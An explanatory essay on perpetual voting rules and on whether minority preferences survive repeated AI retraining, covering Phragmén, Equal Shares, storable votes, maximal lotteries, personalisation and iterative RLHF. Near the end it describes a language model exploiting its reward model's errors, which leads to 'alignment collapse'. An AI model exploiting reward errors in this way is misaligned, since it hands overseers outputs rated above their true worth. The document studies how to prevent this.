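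The proof does not supply a practical rule, but Kozachinskiy and colleagues also describe one that is easy to run and has a weaker guarantee. It multiplies a voter's weight by a fixed factor slightly above 1 after each loss, and picks the option whose opponents have the least total weight. With two options, losses then grow at most in proportion to T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is about 464, not counting the other factors in the bound. Favouring the voter who has lost most does much worse, and can leave someone losing half the time even if no two voters conflict more than once.

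These results help people whose opponents keep changing, but not a permanent minority. In the opening example, each of the 40 voters conflicts with each of the 60 in every round, so C equals T, the total number of rounds, and the limit is at least T. In any such pair, one voter must lose at least half the rounds.

### A share of rounds for every group

A permanent minority can get its share if the voting rule guarantees influence to groups of voters. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, start from the requirement that a group making up α percent of the voters should control α percent of the rounds if its members always agree. If they agree in only half the rounds, they should control half as many. Nobody has to define the groups in advance, because the guarantee covers every set of voters whose ballots overlap.

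Proportional justified representation, described earlier, counts a round towards a group's share if any member approves the winner. Each member can therefore end up approving very few of the winners. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, two of four voters both approve a in all eight rounds, but one also approves b and the other also approves c. The pair gets its four rounds if b wins twice and c wins twice, but each voter approves only two of the winners. *Extended justified representation* instead requires at least one member to approve the winner in as many rounds as the group is owed. The remaining members form a slightly smaller group with its own claim, so the benefit is not limited to one person.

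Sequential Phragmén, which Lackner and Maly call Perpetual Phragmén, adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the winner's supporters share. An option's score is 1 plus the total load its supporters already carry, divided by the number of supporters. The calculation leaves out any supporter whose load is so high that including them would raise the score. The option with the lowest score wins. With 60 voters against 40, the first scores are 1/60 and 1/40, so the majority wins. In the second round the scores are 2/60 and 1/40, so the minority wins. The series continues as it did for the five friends. Unlike the 1/(1 + past wins) rule, this method adds less load to a voter for a win that many others share.

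Under the Method of Equal Shares, described earlier, voters pay for decisions from a budget of 1 each. With n voters and T rounds, each decision costs n/T, and the rule picks the option whose supporters can cover that cost with the lowest maximum payment per person. If the 100 voters have ten issues to decide, each decision costs 10. The 60 can buy one for 1/6 each and the 40 for 1/4 each, so the 60 win the first six rounds and run out of money. The 40 then win the last four. Both groups get their exact share, but the minority wins nothing until the seventh round.

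A group can lose its whole share because of that wait. In another of the paper's examples, 70 voters want a and 30 want b in the first seven of ten rounds. In the last three, the 70 still agree, but the 30 all want different things. The 70 spend their budgets on the first seven rounds. The 30 still have all their money but no longer agree on anything to buy. The usual ways of filling the remaining rounds give those to the 70 as well. The 30 agreed in seven rounds and should have won two, but they get none.

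What a rule can guarantee therefore depends on what it knows about the future:

| Known in advance | Rule | Guarantee for groups that always agree | Guarantee for groups that sometimes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sequential Phragmén | Some member approves the winner in the group's share of rounds | The same, with a smaller share |
| The number of rounds | Equal Shares | One member personally approves that many winners | None |
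| Every ballot in every round | Proportional Approval Voting | One member personally approves that many winners | The same, with a smaller share |

Proportional Approval Voting chooses the outcomes of all the decisions together. It gives 1 point for a voter's first win, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and maximises the total across voters. For groups that agree only sometimes, no rule can match this method's guarantee without having all the ballots in advance. Nobody knows whether a rule with no information about the future can match even the guarantee of Equal Shares.

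Chandak and colleagues also applied these rules to anonymised ballots from American elections in 2020 and 2022. Their data included 41 voting districts in Shasta County, California, with an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters each. Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option in each contest, and average satisfaction was almost the same. But the voters cast those ballots under the existing system and might have voted differently under another.

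### Saving votes for what matters most

All these rules count every win equally, which can make them share decisions badly. Casella and colleagues give an example in which a group of 55 voters and a group of 45 care about different issues. The table shows how much a win is worth to each member.

| Issue | Each of the 55 | Each of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If the majority wins everything, the total value is 55 × 6 = 330. Letting the minority win issue 3 raises the total to 410, but letting the minority win issue 1 instead lowers the total to 210. The minority wins one issue out of three in both cases, so a rule based only on approvals scores both outcomes the same.

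Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let voters show how much they care about each issue. Each voter has one regular vote per issue and a stock of bonus votes to cast whenever they like. This resembles the fixed budget of claims described earlier, but without a quota for each type of answer. A minority can save its bonus votes for an issue it cares about strongly, and wins if the majority doesn't care enough to respond with its own.

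Casella and colleagues tested the idea with 167 students, most in committees of three against two. Each student had two bonus votes to use on a pair of issues, and each issue was worth between 1 and 100 points to them. In some sessions, members of the same group could value an issue differently, and in others they all valued it equally. The efficiency figures below show how much storable votes and majority voting each gained over choosing at random, as a share of what a perfect decision-maker could gain. For groups whose members could value issues differently, the figures also include one session with five against four.

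| | Members value issues differently | Members value issues equally |
|---|---|---|
| Minority wins, predicted | 19% | 25% |
| Minority wins, observed | About 15% | 20–25% |
| Minority member's earnings relative to a majority member's, predicted | 26% | 38.5% |
| The same, observed | 16–20% | 33–45% |
| Change in efficiency, predicted | −4 points | +7 points |
| Change in efficiency, observed | Almost −10 points | +2 points |

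The minority won nearly as often as theory predicted, but the effect on efficiency was worse than predicted in both cases. Students often departed from their best strategy, but they fairly consistently cast more votes on issues worth more to them, which was enough to give the minority most of the expected benefit. Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues later simulated the effect of a bonus vote in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (2008), using people's responses about how strongly they felt. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, there was an 85 to 95 percent chance that total welfare rose.

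But storable votes do not guarantee a minority its proportional share. If the 60 and the 40 use them for two issues, with two bonus votes per voter, the 40 can cast at most 120 votes on one issue. The 60 can cast 120 on both by splitting their bonus votes evenly, so the 40 can force a tie at best. A majority of 61 could always win both. Casella and colleagues prove that a minority of any size can expect some wins if the series is long enough and the stock of bonus votes is large enough, but its members still have to decide when to use their bonus votes. Lackner prefers rules that secure a fair share without this kind of strategy.

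### What proportionality costs

Proportional rules also satisfy fewer people in total than majority voting. If 60 people always disagree with the other 40, majority voting satisfies 60 people in every round. If the minority gets its way in 40 percent of the rounds, the average falls to 52, a drop of 13 percent.

Dividing the rounds proportionally can reduce the average number of people satisfied by a much larger fraction when the largest group is small. Suppose ten of 100 voters share a favourite and the other 90 each want something different. Choosing the shared favourite every time satisfies ten people per round. If the ten instead get 10 percent of the rounds and the others get 1 percent each, the average falls to 1.9 people per round.

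In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) works out how large this loss can be. The weakest guarantee, justified representation, gives every voter at least one win when each approves something in every round and there are at least as many rounds as voters. With n voters and T rounds, the highest possible number of approvals is at most

T / (T − n + 2√n − 1)

times the highest number compatible with this guarantee. For 100 voters, the factor is at most 5.3 over 100 rounds, 1.7 over 200 and 1.09 over 1,000. One win per voter matters less and less as the series grows. A proportional share grows with the series, so its cost need not shrink. Teh proves that the factor can stay in proportion to √n even when there are many times more rounds than voters.

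These figures count every approval equally, so they are a poor measure of welfare when a minority cares much more than the majority, as on issue 3 in Casella and colleagues' example.

### Rankings instead of approvals

Many elections use rankings instead of approvals, and so does much of the feedback that AI developers collect. A ranking doesn't show which options a voter approves of. A voter might find their second choice nearly as good as their first, or unacceptable. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) therefore look for a single series of results that is proportional no matter how far down the rankings approval extends.

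A group that agrees in every round can still get proportional justified representation if the line is the same for all voters within each round, even if it moves between rounds. The only information the rule needs is the number of rounds. A group that agrees in only some rounds is harder to protect. If the line never moves, a rule can guarantee this group's share, but only if it has every ballot in advance. If the line can move between rounds, no rule can guarantee the group's share, even with every ballot in advance.

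No rule can guarantee exact proportionality if each voter can have a different line. In that setting, letting voters take turns comes as close to proportionality in the worst case as any rule can. Even when all voters share the same line throughout, no rule can guarantee extended justified representation in general.

### Voters who miss rounds

A rule that takes past results into account also needs a way to treat people who were absent. If it counts every missed round as a loss, people gain an advantage by being absent. Suppose four of the five friends agree on four dinners in a row while the fifth is away. Under Perpetual Consensus, the four friends' weights fall from 1 to 0 and the absent friend's rises to 5. The fifth friend then returns and alone decides where everyone eats.

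*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting a model vote for each absent person. The model learns from that person's past ballots how much they value features such as cost, then approves the options it predicts they would approve. Shah and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with 14 voters in one group and six in another. Absences lengthened losing streaks under two voting rules, Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Phragmén. They also made influence more unequal under Perpetual Consensus, but slightly more equal under Perpetual Phragmén. When models voted for the absent people, losing streaks and inequality of influence stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds.

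The simulation made the delegates' task easier than it would be in practice. Apart from some random noise, the simulated voters had fixed preferences of exactly the form the delegates were built to learn. Members of both groups were also equally likely to be absent. If members of a minority stop voting because they always lose, the delegates will have little to learn from and may miss later changes in the minority's views.

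### Rights, and groups that change

Some decisions should not be settled by giving each group its turn to win. A group with 40 percent of the votes can reasonably expect to choose two restaurants out of five, but that share does not entitle it to take away someone else's rights in two decisions out of five. A minority also should not have to use up its wins to defend its own rights. Casella and colleagues leave basic rights to constitutions and courts, and offer storable votes for cases where a majority keeps overriding a minority's preferences. Lackner warns that the case for including every minority may not hold in high-stakes politics, particularly when some people hold extreme views that harm society.

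Dividing decisions in proportion to group size also favours groups that stay united. Under the 1/(1 + past wins) rule, a united group of 40 wins two of the first five rounds against a group of 60. If the 40 split into four groups of ten with different favourites, none of them wins any of the first five. After ten rounds, the 60 have won six times either way, but a united 40 would have won the other four, while each group of ten has won only once. The 40 could do better by agreeing on a compromise, although members with unusual views might then get little of what they want.

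When voters change sides, the rule still counts wins from their old alliances. Suppose the united 40 have won four of ten rounds, and ten of the 60 then join them. Both groups now have 50 voters, but each of the original 40 has a weight of 1/5 and everyone else has 1/7. The group that grew therefore wins the next two rounds, as if the 40 had received less than their share. Lackner's Perpetual Quota rule avoids this by comparing each voter's wins with the support their preferences have had so far. By that measure, both sides had received exactly what they were due after ten rounds, so the eleventh is a tie.

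## Does a minority's preference survive repeated retraining?

Rules that compensate past losers need a record of who lost, but pooled feedback usually doesn't identify who gave it. Alternating aggregation doesn't need that record. To choose each output for the next round's training data, the developer draws one group at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses the output that group prefers. A group with 40 percent of the weight therefore makes about 40 percent of the selections in every round, regardless of earlier results.

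Pooled aggregation first combines everyone's feedback into a single score. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) calculates that with two possible answers, training on such a score can raise the two groups' shares to the 10th or 100th power. A 60/40 split of opinion becomes a 98/2 split in the model's answers at the 10th power, as does a 51/49 split at the 100th. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider training with no anchor, where the model gives only the slightly larger group's answer and a tiny shift in opinion switches it entirely to the other group's. A fixed anchor can keep the minority's answer from disappearing under pooling, but how often it appears depends partly on how common it was in the original model.

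### Averaging the scores or averaging the choices

*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse*, by the team behind *The Alignment Game*, analyses what happens when alternating aggregation repeats. The current model produces a pool of outputs. Reward r₁ governs the selection with probability q, and reward r₂ governs it otherwise. The governing reward picks one output by the same rule as in Ferbach and colleagues' model. After many such selections, the next model learns to imitate them. With very large pools, the update is

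p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [q · e^{r₁(x)} / Z₁ + (1 − q) · e^{r₂(x)} / Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^{r₁} and e^{r₂} over the current model's outputs.

Here each group makes its own selection and the results are then averaged, whereas pooling would average the two rewards before taking the exponential. The outcomes differ because of the Z terms. Once the majority's favourite is common, Z₁ is large, so the majority's selections can hardly make it more common. The minority's selections can still multiply its own favourite many times over while that favourite is rare.

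### How small can the minority be?

Suppose there are two answers. The majority, with weight q, scores A above B by D points, and the minority scores B above A by the same amount. Write k for e^(−D) and a for the share of A in the model's answers. The update becomes

a_{t+1} = a_t · [q / (a_t + (1 − a_t)k) + (1 − q)k / (a_t k + 1 − a_t)]

The share stops changing when the bracket equals 1. If both answers survive, this happens at

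a = (q − (1 − q)k) / (1 − k)

Substituting this value turns the two denominators into q(1 + k) and (1 − q)(1 + k), so the bracket is 1/(1 + k) + k/(1 + k), which is 1. The formula gives a share below 100 percent only if the minority's weight, 1 − q, is more than k/(1 + k). A smaller minority loses its answer altogether. For a 60/40 split, the results are:

| Gap D | How often a person offered one A and one B picks their own group's answer | Minority's long-run share | Smallest minority that survives |
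|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57% | 0% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 28% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 39% | 5% |

If the developer had averaged the two groups' scores instead, the minority's answer would have vanished in every row. With D at 3 and an even start, its share would be about 0.2 percent after ten rounds.

The threshold is easier to state using the second column of the table. A minority survives if the rate at which people pick their own group's answer, when offered one of each kind, is higher than the majority's share of the weight. With a 60/40 split, people must pick their own group's answer more than 60 percent of the time.

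Weakly held minority preferences disappear because, once an answer is rare, the people who prefer it don't pick it often enough to maintain its share. Suppose a pool of 100 outputs contains a single B, which must win 1 percent of selections to keep its share. With D at 1, a minority member picks B 2.7 percent of the time and a majority member 0.4 percent, which averages to 1.3 percent across the group, so B becomes more common. With D at 0.3, the minority member picks B only 1.3 percent of the time, because there are 99 copies of A and A seems nearly as good. The average falls to 0.98 percent, so B slowly disappears.

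The gap D measures how consistently people choose, which is only a rough guide to how much they care. A group may badly need a certain kind of answer and still have a small D if its members judge in a hurry or can't easily tell the answers apart.

### What the general theorem assumes

The paper's own theorem covers any number of outputs, so its result is less exact. Each of the two rewards has a "basin", the set of outputs it scores close to its maximum. The basins must not overlap, and the original model must give some probability to both. Each reward must score the other's basin lower by some margin, and outputs outside both basins must lose probability in every round.

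The remaining uncertainty comes from leakage, the help that one group's selections give to the other group's basin. If κ₁ and κ₂ measure the leakage in each direction, the first basin's long-run share lies between (q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) and q/(1 − κ₂). In the two-answer example, both κs equal k. When D is 3, the bounds are 58 and 63 percent, close to the exact share of 61 percent. When D is 1, they are 37 and 95 percent, and the exact share is 72 percent. At D = 1, the theorem guarantees survival only for minorities above 37 percent, although 27 percent is enough.

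The assumption about outputs outside the basins rules out a good compromise answer. Suppose a third answer, C, scores c points above each group's less preferred answer. Once A and B have settled into their long-run shares, C's share is multiplied by 2e^c/(e^D + 1) each round. If D is 1, C starts to spread when c is above 0.62, and in the 60/40 case it replaces both A and B when c is above 0.71. People who wanted variety may regret this, but neither group loses much. Falahati and colleagues treat such an answer as another basin, which their two-basin theorem does not cover.

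The paper also connects the result to Nash bargaining. John Nash proposed that two parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. In the weighted version, each gain is first raised to a power, q for the first party and 1 − q for the second. If "no deal" means the other side's favourites take over completely, and the parties bargain over how to mix the two basins, the solution gives the first party a share of exactly q.

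Retraining reaches the Nash bargaining solution only when leakage is negligible. With D at 1, the bargaining solution is 60 percent, but the process settles at 72 percent. The update instead maximises Z₁^q · Z₂^(1−q), which rises in every round until the shares stop changing. Like the Nash objective, this is a weighted product, but it multiplies average exponentiated rewards and doesn't subtract what each side would get without a deal. The label "Nash bargaining" therefore fits strong disagreements well but makes the outcome sound better than it is when preferences are mild.

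### Why pairs are not enough

These figures all assume large pools, but most feedback on language models comes from pairs. With pairs, alternating aggregation gives a minority no protection. When a pair contains one A and one B, only the overall chance that A wins affects the next model, whether that chance comes from two groups that disagree or from one group that is unsure. If A wins more than half of these contests, it takes over.

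Suppose people always pick their own group's answer when the pool contains it. A rare B turns up in about K times as many pools as its share of outputs, where K is the size of the pool, and only the minority selects it. It therefore spreads only if K times the minority's weight is more than 1. A group with a tenth of the weight needs pools of more than ten. For a 40 percent minority, the long-run shares are:

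| Outputs in each pool | Minority's long-run share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 32% |
| Very many | 40% |

Small pools reduce the minority's share more when choices are less consistent. With D at 1, pools of four leave this minority with about 7 percent, compared with 28 percent for very large pools. Falahati and colleagues prove that the large-pool formula becomes accurate as K grows, and they tested pools of 16 to 1,024 outputs in a simplified simulation, but neither the proof nor the simulation covers pairs.

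Kim and colleagues identify a related limit on what can be learned from pairwise data. Suppose half of a population ranks three outputs a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Every pairwise contest is a tie, and the same is true of a second population in which half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. But b is the favourite of half the second population and of nobody in the first. A developer with only the pooled totals cannot tell these populations apart, and so cannot give each group's favourite its proper share.

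Kim and colleagues work out which shares of first choices are consistent with the totals, then build a policy from that range. For example, an output's share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate against any rival, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to every rival. The developer could instead record which comparisons came from the same person, fit a separate reward model to each group, and use those models to select from large pools of outputs. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that needs no predefined groups. It fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the population's pairwise preferences.

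### What the experiments found

The main image experiment in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* reused Ferbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 setup and ran it for 25 rounds, with each preference favouring one class of photograph. Entropy measures the variety of classes, from 0 if every image belongs to one class to 2.3 if all ten are equally common. The FID score compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better.

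| Preferences and their weights | Class entropy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One preference | 0.03 | 100.0 |
| Two, 90/10 | 0.01 | 90.1 |
| Two, 80/20 | 0.11 | 85.3 |
| Two, 70/30 | 0.04 | 83.2 |
| Two, 60/40 | 0.79 | 80.2 |
| Two, 50/50 | 1.10 | 77.6 |
| Five, equal | 1.69 | 35.9 |

Retraining on several equally weighted preferences clearly preserved variety, but the results for smaller groups are much less encouraging. If a preference with 30 percent of the weight had kept 30 percent of the images, the entropy would have been about 0.61. The observed entropy was 0.04, which is what a 99.4/0.6 split would give, so that preference had almost disappeared. This is consistent with the formula for two outputs if D is below about 0.85. Entropy also doesn't rise steadily as the smaller weight increases, so chance may explain some of the differences.

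A second image experiment replaced the classes with three reward models that predict people's taste in pictures. FID was between 60 and 72 after retraining on a single reward, between 52 and 58 with pairs of rewards, and about 44 with all three. When one reward was left out of the mixture, images became about as uniform by that reward's standard as they did under single-reward curation, so alternating between rewards does not help a group whose preferences are missing from the mixture.

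The text experiment used a small GPT-2 model and two preferred answer lengths. The further apart the preferred lengths were, the more varied the model's answer lengths stayed over 20 rounds. But this variation could mean either that the model wrote some answers that suited each group, or that it wrote many answers of in-between lengths that suited neither.

The most realistic test retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. In each round the model wrote 500 continuations, and a helpfulness or safety reward was used to select among them. Selecting for helpfulness alone made the model less safe, and selecting for safety alone made it less helpful. Alternating equally between the two rewards kept both qualities at competitive levels. With alternation, about 60 percent of word pairs in the outputs were distinct, compared with 47 to 49 percent with a single reward. Perplexity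 on ordinary text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, rose by about 6 with alternation and by 8 or 9 with a single reward. These results are useful for balancing two qualities, but they provide little evidence about groups whose wishes exclude each other, because a single answer can be both helpful and safe. The test also didn't include a minority preference, since the two rewards had equal weight.

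### A lottery over answers

If pools are large and people always pick their favourite, alternating aggregation becomes random dictatorship, the rule that draws one ballot at random and follows it. Each group's favourite is then chosen with probability equal to the group's share of voters, even if the group prefers it only mildly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also compares a language model before any feedback training to a random dictatorship, in which the voters are the people who wrote its training text and those who wrote more have more influence.

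A lottery is easier to accept for training data than for an election, because with so many draws each group's share stays close to its weight. If a round makes 2,500 selections, a group with 40 percent of the weight will make between about 950 and 1,050 of them in 19 rounds out of 20. The lottery also doesn't have to produce a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about people's values, a single model that answers randomly can match the lottery's average effect on everyone, exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

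Random dictatorship is strategyproof, but alternating aggregation with less consistent choosers is not. In the 60/40 example with D at 1, the minority ends up with 28 percent. If its members choose as consistently as people with a gap of 3 would, and the majority doesn't change, the minority's share rises to 60 percent. If the majority does the same, the minority's share falls back to 39 percent. Asking each person drawn to name a single favourite would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it would also give weak and strong preferences the same weight.

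Proportional shares are also plainly wrong for some outputs. Suppose 2 percent of feedback givers want a model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. A proportional model would explain it 2 percent of the time when asked, and anyone who asked 35 times would have about an even chance of getting the explanation. Users can repeat a question as often as they like, whereas voters can't have an election rerun until their preferred candidate wins. Someone therefore has to decide which outputs developers must exclude before any lottery begins.

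Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a different safeguard, a floor under each person's welfare. The developer maximises total welfare on the condition that nobody falls below the floor, which could be the welfare they would get from a model that answered at random. In effect, this gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. They tested the method on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers. Maximising total welfare without a floor, ordinary pooled training and random dictatorship all left some people worse off than random answers would have. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for the drop.

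A floor protects people by their own standards, and that would include the person who wants the pathogen instructions, so it can't replace a ban on harmful outputs. It also depends on people's reports of how strongly they feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

### Taking turns over time

Groups of people often share decisions by taking turns. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest that an AI system could do the same by reflecting different people's values at different times, which they call temporal pluralism. In its simplest form, each person gets their way a fair fraction of the time.

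People can get their preferred outcome a fair number of times overall and still wait a long time for it, so they propose scoring the whole sequence of decisions. The developer chooses how to measure each person's satisfaction so far, when to measure it, and how to combine the results. In their example, adapted from Lackner's, an assistant books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred food so far, and at the end it multiplies all the counts together.

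Suppose three friends again want French food and two want Indian, and the assistant books 20 dinners. If it books six French and four Indian dinners in each set of ten, every count is positive. If it books ten French dinners first, then two French and eight Indian, the totals are the same, but the two friends who want Indian food have a count of zero after ten dinners, so the whole product is zero. Counting only at the end would not distinguish these schedules. Counting after every dinner would make the product zero for every schedule, because the first dinner always leaves someone with a count of zero.

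Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant needs some memory of the past to do well on such a score, and that some periods matter more than others. Their paper is a proposal, and they do not test a system on real users.

Giving groups turns by whole retraining rounds is a poor way to preserve a minority's preference. If one group's preference governs an entire round of large-pool curation, it multiplies the odds of its answer by e^D. The next group's round multiplies the other answer's odds by the same factor, so equal turns cancel out, but any surplus of turns accumulates. With D at 1 and an even start, six majority rounds and four minority rounds leave the majority's answer at 88 percent. After 50 rounds in the same proportion, it is above 99.9 percent. Alternating between rounds therefore has the same long-run result as pooling the scores, while alternating between selections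 within each round can preserve both answers. Falahati's thesis similarly distinguishes preferences applied jointly in curation, which can stay in balance, from preferences applied in sequence, where one can come to dominate.

Restarting from the original model each round would stop the accumulation, but with D at 3, every user would then get the majority's preferred answer 95 percent of the time from one release and the minority's 95 percent of the time from another. Friends choosing a restaurant can wait a week for Indian food, but a user who needs a certain kind of medical explanation can't wait for the next release and may leave before it comes.

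### Shares across users, topics and samples

A dinner group goes to one restaurant at a time, but one AI model answers millions of people at once, so a single release can divide influence among them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding deployed systems to the proportional standard described earlier, under which x percent of the people affected should be able to influence at least x percent of decisions.

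Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps school students find degree courses. No single answer can list every university, but if the chatbot keeps leaving out one that offers suitable courses, it treats that university unfairly. If it consistently favours large institutions, it treats small ones unfairly as a group. An auditor could look for both patterns in a long record of answers. The researchers do not recommend a particular mechanism for producing fair answers, and they leave open who counts as affected and how much weight each group deserves.

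The simplest way to divide influence is across samples, so that the same question gets the majority's preferred answer 60 percent of the time and the minority's 40 percent. This preserves variety, but as with dividing rounds proportionally, an average of only 52 percent of users get an answer that suits them, compared with 60 percent if the model always gives the majority's answer. On questions of opinion, the model can avoid the choice by showing both answers side by side, but an AI agent that has to send an email can send only one version.

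Dividing influence by topic can be better for everyone than randomizing the model's answers. Suppose a majority and a minority disagree about how a model should handle two topics. Each majority member gets 3 points if the model follows the majority's preference on the first topic and 1 point if it does so on the second. For the minority, the values are reversed. If the model answers at random on both topics, following the majority 60% of the time and the minority 40%, majority members average 2.4 points and minority members 1.6. If each group instead decides the topic it cares about more, everyone gets 3. The developer has to find out which topic matters more to each group, which may take something like the fixed budget of claims described earlier.

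### Giving each user their own answer

Many disagreements need no compromise. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent want careful caveats. A model trained on their average will be direct with everyone, and it may be the wrong tool for someone who is regularly in the minority. A personalised model can be direct with one user and careful with another.

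A handful of ratings is too little data to train a full model for each person. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent each user by a few numbers, much as Freedman's proposal represents jurors, and use those numbers to adjust a shared model. They also relay a warning that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it.

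Personalisation removes a conflict only if the answer mainly affects the person who asked. In one case that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, people disagreed about who should receive a donated kidney. An AI system that helps allocate kidneys can't follow each person's view, because there is one kidney and several patients. Fake reviews and misleading political adverts also affect people other than the user who asks for them, since others will read them. For these decisions, someone still has to combine conflicting preferences or set a limit that applies to everyone.

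Personal models also inherit the effects of earlier rounds on the common model. Suppose a user wants answer B nine times out of ten. If the common model gives A and B equally often, the adjustment has to multiply B's odds by nine. The ten pooled rounds with D at 3 left B at about 0.2 percent, so after them the adjustment has to multiply B's odds by about 3,600. If B has disappeared, no reweighting of the model's answers can bring it back.

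## What changes when each round alters the next round's options, voters and preferences?

When a model stops giving an answer, people can't choose that answer in the next round, because they compare only what the latest model writes. An election would have the same problem if the incumbent wrote the next ballot. If a model gives answers A and B equally often, half of all random pairs contain one of each. If it gives A 90 percent of the time, 18 percent of pairs contain both, and at 99 percent only about 2 percent do. The developer therefore learns less about an answer as it becomes rarer.

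The voters and their preferences can change as well. Users who dislike a model may leave, and those who stay may come to prefer what it gives them.

### Near-duplicates on the ballot

When a model tends to give one answer, many pairs contain two versions of it. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's outputs for a prompt tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions depends largely on the model and on how the developer samples from it, but near-duplicates can still change the Borda scores that the reward model learns.

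Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B. The model also writes B′, a slightly clumsier version of B. Everyone prefers B to B′, and 60 percent prefer A to B′. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons. B wins 40 percent against A and all of them against B′, an average of 70 percent. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore scores B about 0.31 above A. Without B′, it would score A 0.41 above B.

The size of this effect depends on how people choose between the two versions of B. If they pick at random, A stays ahead. With one copy, B overtakes A only if more than 80 percent of people prefer B to the copy. With ten clumsy copies, that threshold falls to 62 percent. So a mild preference about wording, repeated over many copies, can outweigh the majority's view of the substance.

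Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions. An output's weight is the share of all possible outputs that lie closer to it than to any other candidate output. Procaccia and colleagues prove that a near-duplicate then gets almost the same score as the original and hardly changes the scores of other outputs.

The proof assumes that preferences change gradually as outputs change, which implies that people are almost evenly split between near-copies. The example breaks this assumption. With weights of one half for A and one quarter for each version of B, B's lead shrinks from 0.31 to 0.11 but does not disappear. The developer also has to define which outputs count as close, because two medical answers with nearly identical text can give very different advice if they recommend different doses.

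Maximal lotteries avoid part of the problem, since exact copies do not affect them. Approximate copies can, however close they are to the original.

### A model that shapes its next reward model

A language model's outputs also determine what its next reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model leads by producing outputs, and the reward model follows by fitting people's feedback on them.

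Write θ for the language model's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Let J(θ, φ) be the usual training objective, the average score minus the penalty for leaving the anchor. Let φ*(θ) be the reward model that best fits the feedback on θ's outputs. A developer who took the next reward model into account would maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

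The first term measures how changing the outputs affects the average score when the scoring stays the same. The second, which the paper calls the parameter-steering term, measures how the same change affects the score by altering the next reward model. Standard training computes only the first term.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission can lead to what they call alignment collapse. The language model produces more of the outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The developer then retrains the reward model on those outputs, and its errors get worse over many rounds.

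It isn't obvious why they should get worse, since honest feedback on an overrated output should lower its score. In the paper's smaller experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted, and a larger reward model made standard training work much better. A reward model that is too simple may be able to correct one error only by making another, which the language model then exploits. Weak reward models may therefore contribute as much to the problem as repetition does.

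The proposed correction, foresighted policy optimization, adds the missing term back. In its simplest practical form, the corrected score of an output is

r − γ · s · (r − U)

where r is the reward model's score, U is the output's true value to people, s measures how strongly training on the output would change its own score, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one output scores 8 but is worth only 5, while another scores 7 and is worth 7. With γ · s at 0.5, their corrected scores are 6.5 and 7, so the second output now wins.

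This formula simplifies the exact term by considering only how an output's own score would change. The exact term favours any output whose feedback would raise the next reward model's scores for the language model's outputs in general. That isn't clearly good, since a reward model that gives higher scores may be a worse one. The simplification ties the correction more closely to the truth. Gauthier and colleagues show that foresight leads to better outcomes in a simple linear model and in their experiments, but they don't prove it in general.

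Developers also don't know U, or they would not need a reward model. The paper's second version therefore uses the change in an output's score between the last two reward models as an estimate of the error. If the latest update lowered a score, the method treats the score as still too high and lowers it further.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight candidate answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest corrected score. A frozen copy of the model stood in for human judges. Another language model then compared how the trained models answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

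| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the judge's preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction using past reward models, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |
| Correction using the judge's preferences, against past reward models | 446 | 232 | 139 | 66% |

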